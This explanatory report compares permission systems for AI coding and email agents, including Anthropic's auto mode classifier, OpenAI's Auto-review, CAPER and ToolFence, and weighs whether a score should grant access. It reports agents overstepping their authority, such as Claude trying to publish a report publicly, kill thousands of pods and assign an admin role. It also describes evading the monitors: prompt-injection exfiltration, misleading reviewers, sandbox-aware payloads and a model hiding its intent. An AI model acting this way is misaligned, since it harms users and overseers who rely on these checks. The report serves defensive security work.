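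Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacts to how sweeping a command looks and doesn't check who owns each item. It missed 94.4% of unauthorized actions when the request named a single item and 77.6% when the request covered a wide range, though differences between the tasks explain part of the gap. A command to cancel one job looks routine even if it's the wrong job. The classifier would need the list of jobs and owners to detect the mistake, but Claude Code removes such lists to protect the classifier from prompt injection.

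The gain for users was therefore small. The agent safely completed 38 of the 128 tasks without any checks and 42 with auto mode.

### Why 81% and 17% can both be right

The difference between AmPermBench's miss rates and Anthropic's 17% is much too large to be chance, but the test sets differ in difficulty. Anthropic used cases where someone had noticed that an agent had overstepped during normal work. Ji and colleagues put authorized and unauthorized items next to each other, so that telling them apart required knowing the exact limits. They say the two rates aren't directly comparable. The 81% also includes edits that the classifier never saw.

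A company's miss rate depends on how often its agents meet each kind of case. If a fifth of the dangerous actions were like those the classifier evaluated in AmPermBench and the rest were like Anthropic's, the miss rate would be 0.2 × 70.3% + 0.8 × 17%, or about 28%. A company whose staff often give vague instructions about shared systems should expect a higher rate.

AmPermBench has weaknesses too. It ran each request only once, and a language model judged the actions. A person who checked 50 of those judgments agreed with 44, although changing the six disputed ones would barely alter the result. Some of the labels seem strict. In the widest version of the job requests, the user says "the stale jobs" rather than "my stale jobs", yet the benchmark counts only the user's own jobs as authorized.

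Anthropic has since changed the classifier. By November, its list of blocked actions included changes to a shared cluster that affect other people's jobs, which closely matches one of the AmPermBench tasks. The April results for that task may therefore be out of date.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review, but it reviews a smaller share of actions. Codex normally works in a sandbox, where fixed limits determine which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It has to ask before doing anything outside those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a second agent answers these requests in place of the user, while the sandbox stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, this reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorization.

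*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI staff's experience with letting a model approve an agent's actions. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex, the agent, found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

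The 99.1% approval rate that OpenAI measured on real requests is a measure of convenience. It doesn't measure how many of the approved actions were harmful. OpenAI tested safety mostly with synthetic tests, in which the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions. It also caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI also counted destructive deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious.

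Auto-review's 9.7% rate doesn't show that it is better than auto mode, whose rate was 17%. OpenAI's rate comes from synthetic cases and Anthropic's from real ones, and Anthropic's classifier did much better on synthetic leaks than on real cases. OpenAI's rate also lies within the wide interval around Anthropic's.

Trębacz and colleagues report that red-teamers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and that OpenAI doesn't expect such systems ever to provide deterministic guarantees. They also warn that Auto-review isn't a defense against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

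### No successes in 720 attacks

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two systems' resistance to prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, which it kept from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times per model in July 2026. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
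| Claude models, permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |

If all 720 attempts against a model were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario tend to have the same result. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the upper bound is about 4%.

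The zero is also weak evidence of how much auto mode's classifier helped, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it corresponds to two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts. At that rate, there would be about a 50% chance that all 720 attacks on a model failed, even with no safeguards.

Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, rather than adapting them to auto mode. Later that summer, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that he says usually gets past auto mode, as Willison (2026) noted in August.

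The results for OpenAI should also be read with caution. Auto-review was associated with a fall of about 70% in successful attacks, from 19.03% to 5.83%. That is a substantial benefit, but much smaller than OpenAI's own figure of 99.3% might suggest. Trajectory Labs used different attacks, some of which may not have involved a request that the reviewer would see. It also used its own browser connection, without the protections that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their browser products. Anthropic adds that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before the results were published.

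### Judging what a command does

Auto mode and Auto-review both judge an action before it happens, largely from the text of the command and the conversation. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same command can be safe in one workspace and destructive in another. Programmers often type "make clean" to delete files that they can easily regenerate, but a project file called a Makefile determines what the command deletes. It may remove only temporary files in one project, and the source code and its entire history in another.

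Their system, CAPER, runs the command before deciding. It works as follows:

1. CAPER saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records what happens, but doesn't yet show the agent the output.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of files changed, secrets read and connections attempted.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's request.
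5. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested CAPER on SABER, a benchmark of 682 coding tasks in which an obvious way of doing the work causes harm. With CAPER, 6.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six other systems and 19.7% with no approval step. Auto mode had the lowest rate of the six, but the researchers ran it with a model from OpenAI as the classifier and one from the Chinese company Z.ai as the agent. They therefore tested auto mode's design rather than the product as Anthropic runs it.

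Some of CAPER's advantage on SABER may come from blocking more commands. It blocked 23.7%, compared with 10.1% for auto mode, and the benchmark doesn't measure how many of those blocks were mistakes. The agent also completed fewer tasks safely with CAPER (48.6%) than with no approval step (57.4%), though more than with auto mode (44.0%).

A second benchmark, by Wu and colleagues, distinguishes approvers that judge well from those that are just strict. It has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. An approver that reads only the request and command can't tell the two apart, so it can block more of the dangerous tasks only by blocking more of the safe twins. The table shows how the same approving model performed when the researchers gave it different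 information.

| What the model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects (CAPER) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but the model still blocked most of the safe twins because the prediction left it uncertain. With observed effects, it blocked almost none of them. Auto mode, with the same substitute models as before, blocked 3.9% of the harmful commands and 3.9% of the safe twins.

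The same information is less useful after the fact. In another system, YoloFS, the agent sees a summary of its changes after each command and can undo them. Even so, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, because the agent often didn't undo anything. On SABER, YoloFS did slightly worse than no approval, and the researchers note that nobody can take back a password once it has been sent.

CAPER's results come from one run per task, and the researchers built the twin benchmark themselves by adapting an earlier one. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows about CAPER. Such an attacker could write a program that does nothing harmful when it detects a sandbox, or one that waits a week before deleting anything. CAPER reviews only shell commands and, like auto mode, leaves file edits to other checks.

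CAPER also can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, so it switches the network off. If Alice's assistant tried to email a file through CAPER, the report could show the attempted connection before anything went out. The model would still have to judge whether Alice had permission to send the file there, which running the command doesn't reveal.

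## Should a score be able to grant permission?

With auto mode and Auto-review, a model's judgment replaces a user's approval. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the judgment can change, since a score can affect an access decision in three ways.

### Refusing, demanding proof and granting

Suppose Alice's employer keeps its fixed rules and adds a filter that scores every email her assistant proposes to send. The employer could use the score to

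- refuse an email that the rules permit
- demand more proof, such as a phone call to the customer, before sending an email that the rules permit
- grant permission for an email that no rule permits.

The rules block Alice's request to send Mr. Patel's file to his accountant if nobody has recorded the accountant's new address. But if the score can grant permission and the request looks harmless, the file is sent anyway.

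If the score can only refuse, the assistant sends an email when

the rules permit it AND the score is below the threshold

However bad the filter is, it can't cause a leak that the rules would have prevented. If the score can grant permission, the condition becomes

the rules permit it OR the score is below the threshold

and every miss among the emails that the rules refuse is a new leak.

Letting a score grant permission can still be worthwhile. Suppose the rules refuse 1,000 emails in a month, of which 900 are harmless requests like Alice's and 100 shouldn't go out. The filter has the same 10% miss rate and 5% false block rate as in the earlier example.

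| | Harmless emails refused | Bad emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 900 | 0 |
| Score can grant permission | 45 | 10 |

The employer avoids 855 wrong refusals but allows 10 leaks. That is a good trade if a leak is less than 85.5 times as bad as a wrong refusal. But if an attacker finds a wording that passes and uses it to get 50 more files, there are 60 leaks, and the trade is good only if a leak is less than about 14 times as bad.

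It isn't always obvious whether a score is granting permission. When a bank's website skips the text-message code because a customer is using her usual laptop, the score may seem only to reduce the proof she has to give. But if the bank's policy requires the code, the score has granted an exception. In general, a score is granting permission if the same request would fail under the fixed rules without the filter.

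Few people object to using a score to refuse a request or require proof, apart from concerns about false blocks. Most of the disagreement is about using a score to grant permission, and the case against doing so has four premises.

### Authority is a recorded fact

The first premise follows from Bhattarai and Vu's argument that authorization is a property of the deployment, not of the text. If somebody has given Alice permission, there is a record of it that the software can look up, and estimating the answer instead only adds error.

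However, a record of what Alice may do doesn't show what she meant by a request. *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "email Mike about the project update". If Alice asks this and knows two Mikes, she probably has permission to email both, so something other than the permission record has to interpret which one she meant.

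This objection is a good argument for using a model to interpret requests, but a weaker one for letting it grant permission. A model that picks the wrong Mike makes a mistake within the user's permissions, while one that approves an unknown address extends them. If the user is present, the agent can ask her and record her answer instead of relying on an estimate. The objection is stronger when an agent works overnight, or asks so often that people stop reading the questions.

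*SoK* also offers a proof that fixed permissions fail. In the proof, an agent runs another program and deletes everything if that program ever stops. Anyone who could always tell in advance whether such an agent was safe could also tell whether any program would ever stop. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed that no general method can solve. So no general method can determine in advance whether an arbitrary agent will ever attempt a forbidden action.

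A permission gate doesn't have to make that prediction, though, because it blocks the deletion when the agent attempts it. The proof is a reason to check every action as it happens, but not a reason to prefer a score over a gate, since a filter can't solve the halting problem either. The survey's better argument is that a permitted action can become harmful when the agent has read something malicious.

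Its remedy is a ratio that changes as the agent works:

safety margin = (trust in the agent's information × trust in its plan) ÷ risk of the action

The action runs if the ratio is above a high threshold, the system blocks it if the ratio is below a low one, and the user has to confirm it if the ratio is in between. Suppose the thresholds are 2 and 1, the two trust values are 0.9 and 0.8, and the risk is 0.3. The ratio is 0.9 × 0.8 / 0.3 = 2.4, so the action runs. If the agent then reads an unfamiliar web page and trust in its information drops from 0.9 to 0.4, the ratio drops to about 1.1 and the user has to confirm.

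That is a sensible response to the web page. But if the page looks reputable, trust may stay at 0.9 and the action will run. Trust and risk scores are also much harder to check than an entry in a permission record.

### Whoever wants access can shape the evidence

An attacker can write a request that looks harmless. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns in its guidance on human approval that someone could manipulate a classifier into marking a request as low-risk. It recommends treating fixed logic as authoritative and a model's classification as an optional input that that logic rechecks.

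In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, such as a name field. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the database its instructions separately from the user's text. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

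He recommends giving a model that processes somebody's text only that person's privileges. The rule came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While Alice's assistant reads a stranger's email, it could do only what the stranger could do, whether or not the email is recognized as an attack.

The main objection is that attackers can also steal credentials, and a stolen credential passes a fixed check. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, explains that if someone takes over an agent with broad access to a company's finances, the logs will look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. A filter could still detect that the agent was approving unusual payments at an unusual rate.

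Companies can also withhold from a classifier the inputs that attackers control most easily. Claude Code, for example, removes web pages and files from what its classifier reads.

When credentials are stolen, the rules permit too much. That is a strong reason for using scores to refuse actions or require proof, but not much of a reason for using them to permit more. Withholding inputs from the classifier makes granting permission safer, but it also removes information the classifier may need, such as who owns the job an agent is about to cancel.

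### Any miss rate becomes breaches at high volume

Suppose a filter's scores decide whether to allow a million requests a day that no rule permits. If one in 10,000 is bad and the filter misses 5% of the bad ones, five bad requests will get through every day, or about 1,800 a year. A correct rule that refused all million requests would let no bad ones through.

Rules aren't always correct, though. ASD describes an organization that gives an update agent permission to write almost anywhere on its computers. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The insider isn't in the privileged IT group, but the agent does both because its own permissions allow it to delete the logs. A filter that read the request might have caught this. ASD also criticizes systems that check permissions only at startup, which violates complete mediation, the principle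 that every access should be checked.

A wrong rule is easier to correct than a filter, but it fails on every request that uses it until somebody finds the mistake. Whether filters or rules cause more breaches depends on how many rules are wrong and for how long.

This objection supports checking rules more carefully and adding a filter that can refuse permission. It supports score-based permissions only if the scores would replace rules that are worse than the filter.

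### Decisions need reasons that people can challenge

When a fixed rule refuses Alice's email, she can find out which permission is missing and ask for it. If a filter refuses it with a score of 0.83, she may have nothing to correct. An investigator has the same difficulty after a filter wrongly grants a request. ASD warns that scattered logs can make it hard to tell which component caused a mistake.

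But many models can write down their reasons. An explanation like "The address isn't on the customer's record and arrived in an email this morning" is more useful to Alice than a message that policy 14 denied her request. Large companies also have so many overlapping fixed rules that a decision based on them can be hard to explain.

Logging a model's reasons helps with audits even when its decision was wrong. Logged reasons helped Anthropic see why auto mode's classifier missed some dangerous actions. But a written explanation may not describe what determined the decision, and it doesn't give the person harmed a way to reverse it. A company that wants people to be able to challenge decisions also needs someone with the authority to overrule the model.

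### What the score would replace

The case for letting scores grant permission starts with how users grant it now. Anthropic's study of testers suggested that if a user has written a rule that allows any Python command, or approves every prompt out of habit, the realistic choice is between a model's judgment and almost no judgment.

Supporters also point out that fixed rules can't account for intent. A rule can permit or forbid a force-push, but it can't settle whether the user meant "clean up the PR" to include one. Auto mode's classifier made many of its mistakes on such questions, so classifiers have only a limited advantage over fixed rules here.

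Anthropic argued in March 2026 that the classifier "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable". By August, Anthropic claimed that auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. It described three incidents at Anthropic that auto mode had prevented:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (units of software running on a cluster) and to delete others. This would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.
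- A user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

A fixed rule, such as one barring the agent from granting administrator roles, could have prevented at least the last of these, but somebody would have had to write it beforehand. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic reports that the company no longer depends on hand-maintained lists of permitted commands, so the score has replaced those rules as well as approval clicks.

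Anthropic still uses deny rules and hard denies to limit what the classifier can grant. It also acknowledges that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Willison replied on August 8, the day after Anthropic's announcement. He accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

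He described an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop. A software package comes with instructions to download model files with a helper program before running the tests. The command looks like ordinary setup, but the helper sends out all the data it can reach. A classifier that reads only the command and the conversation has little evidence of this.

Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if someone misled the agents. He and Anthropic agree that a classifier is better than a tired person, but they differ more in what they compare it with. Anthropic mostly compares auto mode with how people use permission prompts today, while Willison also compares it with an agent that couldn't leak the data at all.

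That second comparison matters most for secrets and payments. An agent without access to a password can't leak it, whatever the classifier's miss rate. But many useful tasks need access to something valuable, and Willison says he still has to figure out how to work productively under such limits.

### Where security agencies and other companies stand

Microsoft (2025) distinguishes between probabilistic and deterministic defenses. A probabilistic defense makes an attack less likely to succeed but may not stop every instance. A deterministic defense guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even if other parts of the system are probabilistic. Microsoft prefers deterministic defenses because they provide "hard guarantees", but acknowledges that they aren't always possible. For example, nobody yet knows how to detect every prompt injection deterministically.

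One of Microsoft's examples shows the difference between the two kinds of defense. Johann Rehberger found that a hidden instruction could make an assistant display an image whose web address contained the user's private data. Loading the image sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft blocked this way of sending data, and the block works however the attacker words the instruction. For risks it can't block or detect well enough, Microsoft relies on the user's consent. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it. Microsoft advises combining both kinds of defense because neither is sufficient alone.

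The security agencies put fixed controls first. David C wants designers to focus on safeguards that limit what the system can do, and suggests that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the task may not suit a language model. ASD and its partners recommend checking authorization for every request at a central point. They also want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval.

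They do recommend lowering an agent's trust score when it behaves abnormally, which takes permissions away. They also leave some room for models to approve actions, because they suggest approval by multiple agents for moderate stakes and add a human only for high stakes. But they want organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. In August, ASD (2026) repeated that advice for individuals and recommended having a person review and approve what agents do.

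Google's position is that neither fixed restrictions nor a model's judgment is sufficient. Díaz and colleagues argue that fixed restrictions lack context and can make an agent less useful than necessary, while models are still too easy to manipulate. They want permissions to change with the user's request, but never to exceed limits that somebody authorized beforehand. An agent helping with creative writing, for example, couldn't delete files. Google Cloud likewise puts policy engines outside the model as the first layer of defense. An August 2026 design described in Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* also lets the model do the reasoning while the infrastructure handles the limits.

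Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* lists three properties that are dangerous in combination:

- The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties in one session. Alice's assistant has all three, since it reads strangers' emails, opens customers' files and sends messages. Meta says such an agent needs human approval "or another reliable means of validation". That wording leaves open whether a classifier could be reliable enough.

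OpenAI's Auto-review is the clearest example of a model granting exceptions to a fixed rule, since it approves actions that exceed the sandbox's limits. OpenAI allows this even though it doesn't expect Auto-review to provide deterministic guarantees.

None of these organizations proposes using a score as the only limit on an agent. They disagree about how much a model may approve within the outer limit, and Anthropic and OpenAI allow the most.

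### Older systems that grant access by score

Engineers used scores to grant access before language models existed. In the 2000s, US researchers worried that strict clearance rules kept intelligence from people who needed it. *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng et al., 2007) proposed replacing the yes-or-no rule for secret documents with an estimate of risk, calculated as the probability of a leak multiplied by the damage it would do. This is an example of risk-adaptive access control.

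In this design, the system allows low-risk requests and always refuses those above a fixed risk limit. It can allow requests in between with precautions, such as closer monitoring or a deduction from the person's risk allowance, which limits the total risk they can take. Someone could therefore read a document that the traditional rule would refuse.

NIST's 2020 publication *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207) also allows scores to grant access. It describes systems that don't trust a request just because it comes from inside the company's network. A "trust algorithm" uses information about the request, the user's identity and privileges, the device's state, the resource's requirements, and current threats.

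NIST describes two ways of combining these. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition. A score-based algorithm weights the evidence and grants access if the total exceeds a threshold for that resource. Even ASD and its partners, which are among the more cautious agencies, advise organizations to align their controls for agents with this NIST publication, which permits granting access by score.

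NIST's algorithm is a limited precedent because much of its evidence comes from device records and account history, which an attacker can't change just by rewording a request. Recorded privileges are also among its inputs. A company could give them so little weight that a good device score made up for a missing privilege, or it could require the privilege and use the score only for the rest of the decision.

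Risk-based login mostly uses scores to demand extra proof of identity. The website compares the device, location and time with the user's earlier logins, and asks for a code if something is unusual. A good score doesn't admit someone who lacks the password. Google reported in 2019 that codes sent by text message stopped 100% of automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted attacks in its study. But in one experiment, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when asked. Demanding a code at every login would lock many of them out, so the website uses the score to decide when a code is worth the inconvenience.

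EU payment rules from 2018 normally require two kinds of proof for an online card payment. A payment company may skip this if it assesses the risk as low and its measured fraud rate is below a ceiling. The ceiling is lower for larger payments.

| Largest payment | Highest permitted fraud rate | Fraud per payment of that size |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 |

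This exemption isn't available above €500. A company can use the score to grant it only while its measured fraud rate is low enough, and has to stop if the rate is too high for two quarters in a row.

The arrangement suits payments because customers notice wrong charges and banks can refund them. Alice's employer couldn't easily copy it for medical files. Nobody may notice that a file went to the wrong person, so the measured error rate could be far below the real one, and disclosing a diagnosis can't be undone.

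### Age estimates with an identity check behind them

Websites that must keep children away from certain content often estimate a visitor's age from a photo. If the estimate is high enough, the website lets the visitor in based on that score alone. Otherwise, it asks for identification.

The threshold is usually well above the legal age. The table assumes that estimates are correct on average and that errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of three years.

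| True age | Gets in if the estimate must be at least 18 | Gets in if it must be at least 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 17 | 37% | 0.4% |
| 22 | 91% | 16% |
| 30 | Almost 100% | 95% |

With the higher threshold, far fewer children get in, but 84% of 22-year-olds have to show identification. That is acceptable if showing it is easy. Without this fallback, the website would have to let in many children or turn away most young adults.

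OpenAI introduced a similar arrangement for ChatGPT in January 2026. The system predicts whether a user is under 18 from information such as how old the account is and what times of day it is active. If the prediction is uncertain, the user gets the more restricted version, and adults can remove the restrictions by verifying their age.

Age estimation also shows both sides of the argument about evidence. In July 2025, users in the UK got past Discord's face check by showing it a video game character. In October, Discord disclosed that an attack on a contractor may have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, who had submitted them to appeal age decisions. A stricter check would have prevented some of the cheating, but it would also have required Discord to collect more documents.

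Another reason this precedent doesn't fully carry over to Alice's email is that permission to receive Mr. Patel's file exists only if someone with authority gave it, even if a filter correctly predicts that he would agree. A person is 25 whether or not anybody has recorded it, so an age estimate can be right without a record.

### Verified users and models with fewer safeguards

AI companies have begun to use verified identity to remove restrictions that filters impose. In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a program in which security professionals verify who they are so that OpenAI's safeguards interfere less with their work. In April, it gave users with a higher level of verification access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security tasks. Everyone else still encounters the usual safeguards.

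Here the filter can refuse, but a recorded grant determines who gets the extra capability. This helps people whose honest work looks suspicious. In the billion-message example, virologists and others in similar fields sent 100,000 messages a day, and 5,000 of those were wrongly blocked. If each person sent 20 messages a day, the group had 5,000 people, and verifying each of them once could end nearly all those false blocks.

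Verifying a person's identity doesn't establish their intent. If one in 1,000 of those people meant harm, five would now have access without the filter. Verified accounts are also worth stealing. And if a verified user's agent reads a malicious document, the attacker may benefit from the user's extra access. A company can reduce these risks by removing only the restrictions that the person's work requires and continuing to monitor the account.

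Verification can also exclude people. A student or an independent researcher may be as trustworthy as an employee of a large security company but have less evidence of it. If the AI company uses a model to decide whom to verify, a score still grants permission, but at an earlier stage. The company then decides once per person instead of once per message, so it has more time to check each decision.

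### When the decision is about a person

EU law adds requirements that apply whether or not a system is secure. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right doesn't apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

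A blocked email probably doesn't affect Alice significantly enough for this to apply. It would very likely apply if her employer's software refused Mr. Patel's insurance claim.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the EU considered who makes such a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

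The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank might be unable to explain the score and the agency would have no duty to, which would leave a gap in the protection. The ruling could also apply to a company that sells fraud or identity scores if its customers nearly always follow them.

In February 2025, the Court added in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that providing a complex formula would not be enough. Logged reasons would therefore satisfy this duty only if they accurately described how the system reached its result.

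These rules divide the three powers differently than the security arguments do. Security engineers are most comfortable letting a score trigger a refusal, but refusals are usually what harm people who want a loan or an account. Article 22 can also apply to a fixed rule, because automatically rejecting every applicant below a certain income is also an automated decision.

Having a person make the final decision doesn't necessarily avoid the law either. In the SCHUFA case, the referring German court had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the applicant's score is too low. An employee who simply follows the score gives the applicant little protection, and under the SCHUFA judgment the score may still count as the decision.

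## Combining scores and rules, and checking them in use

Most systems need both rules and scores, so somebody has to settle which of them decides each action. Five questions help:

1. Is the deciding fact on record? If the company has recorded who may receive a file, the software should look that up. If there is nothing to look up, as with whether a message is a threat, a person or a model has to judge.
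2. Can someone undo the action? It takes seconds to move a misfiled email, so a model can decide and a person can check later. Nobody can recall a medical history from a stranger's inbox.
3. Who controls the input? A score deserves less weight when the person who wants the action also writes the evidence for it.
4. What would the worst single error cost? The average is a poor guide if one error in a thousand costs more than the other 999 together.
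5. Who bears a false block? A company notices the fraud it pays for, but its customers bear much of the cost of wrong refusals, so it may be too strict without realizing it.

| | Filing Alice's email in folders | Sending a customer's file | Answering a question about drug doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding fact on record? | No | Yes | No |
| Can someone undo it? | Yes | No | No |
| Who controls the input? | Anyone who emails her | Alice, or an attacker whose text the assistant reads | The user |
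| Worst single error | A late reply | A stranger gets a medical history | Someone is poisoned |
| Who bears a false block? | Alice | Alice and the customer | A nurse and her patient |
| Suitable arrangement | A score alone | A fixed rule, with a score that can only refuse | A score, with easier access for verified nurses |

If the answers conflict, the choice should usually depend on how much harm the worst error would do. Companies rarely have enough data to know how often their filters make that error.

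### A score inside a fixed limit

When an action can't be undone and the fact that decides whether to allow it is on record, a rule should set the limit and the score should only be able to narrow it. Claude Code's deny rules are limits of this kind, and they apply even in the mode that turns off permission prompts.

Adding a rule changes how often the filter's flags are correct. In the first example, 20 of 1,000 requests at Alice's company were bad, and 27% of the filter's blocks were correct. Suppose a new rule stops 18 of the 20 and no harmless requests. The filter now catches 1.8 bad requests on average and still blocks 49 harmless ones, so only 3.5% of its blocks are correct. The company should therefore choose the threshold again after adding the rule, based on how common bad requests are among those the rule permits.

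### Asking for stronger proof

A system can also use a score to choose which cases need more proof. This works well if honest people can supply the proof easily and attackers can't. The proof also has to come through a channel the attacker doesn't control. If an email about Mr. Patel's file looks suspicious, Alice should call the number on his record, because a reply to the email may go to the attacker. Having Alice click "approve" gives much weaker proof, especially if she sees dozens of such prompts a day.

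### Rules that a model proposes

A model can help write rules without taking part in applying them. In June 2026, Meta described a system that works this way for classifying its own data. Privacy controls depend on identifying what each piece of data is, and its name may not be enough to tell. A field called "age" may contain a person's age, which needs protection, or how long a server should keep a temporary copy of something.

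Fixed rules settle about 85% of cases in milliseconds. A language model handles the other 15%, which are new or ambiguous, at about 400 times the computing cost per case. Those cases therefore account for about 99% of the computing, so Meta saves a lot whenever it can turn the model's stable answers into a rule. A new rule goes through several steps:

1. The system finds a pattern in its records and proposes a rule, such as one that combines the team responsible for the data with the type of data.
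2. It tests the rule on cases that people have labelled and that it didn't use to find the pattern.
3. It runs the rule in shadow mode, recording what the rule would have decided without acting on it.
4. A person reviews any rule that could change how Meta protects sensitive data.
5. Software applies the approved rule without the model. Meta revises or withdraws the rule if its quality falls.

A rule can initially rest on little evidence. A rule with several conditions needs at least ten examples, and at least 95% of them must agree, so if there are only ten, all of them must agree. Even ten out of ten is compatible with a rule that is wrong 26% of the time. Meta uses these minimums only to select rules for further testing.

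Testing in shadow mode caught at least one bad rule. The rule would have let Meta classify more data without the model, but it missed more data of one sensitive type, so Meta narrowed it before using it. A new version of the classifier also seemed better when Meta compared it with the same model's earlier answers, but comparing it with separate human labels showed that it had moved away from the policy.

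A person still reviews some cases, for example when the model's calibrated confidence is low, when removing one weak clue changes the answer, or when three model-based judges disagree. The judges use the same model with different instructions, so they may agree because they share a mistake.

Meta doesn't give error rates for the system, so its account is better evidence that the design is practical than that it is accurate. The design suits work in which similar cases recur and people have time to review each rule. If attacks are likely, the rules should depend on facts that attackers can't easily change, such as a courier's delivery records.

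### ToolFence

Agents often need to do things that nobody has written a rule for. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a system that writes rules for each task. A language model reads the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, but no emails or web pages. It lists the permissions the task needs, where each sensitive value must come from, and how often the agent may use each permission.

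For example, if a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the account number must come from that file and the agent may pay only once. Ordinary software checks each proposed action against the list. If an email leads the agent to try to pay the same amount to another account, the software blocks the payment, even though the agent is using the right tool.

In ToolFence, if the agent needs a permission that isn't on the list, a separate model decides whether to add it. Its instructions include "When unsure, deny." In the published instructions for these decisions, this model receives the kind of permission the agent wants and the required source of each value, but not the account number itself. The software still checks every action that uses the new permission, and the model can't switch those checks off.

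The table shows the results for agents that used the model Qwen3-max.

| Benchmark and type of attack | Attacks that succeed, no defense | With ToolFence | Harmless tasks completed, no defense | With ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: instructions in content the agent reads | 21.2% | 0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| ASB: the same, plus false memories | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox: instructions in tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
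| AgentLAB: instructions spread over many steps | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

CaMeL also stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but agents using it completed only 43.1% of the harmless tasks. It took about 13 times as long as an agent with no defense, compared with 1.6 times for ToolFence.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of ToolFence to find out what each contributed. These tests used ASB and another model, Llama 3.3 70B.

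| Version | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 45.4% | 40.1% |
| Initial list only, with no additions | 4.8% | 35.8% |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |
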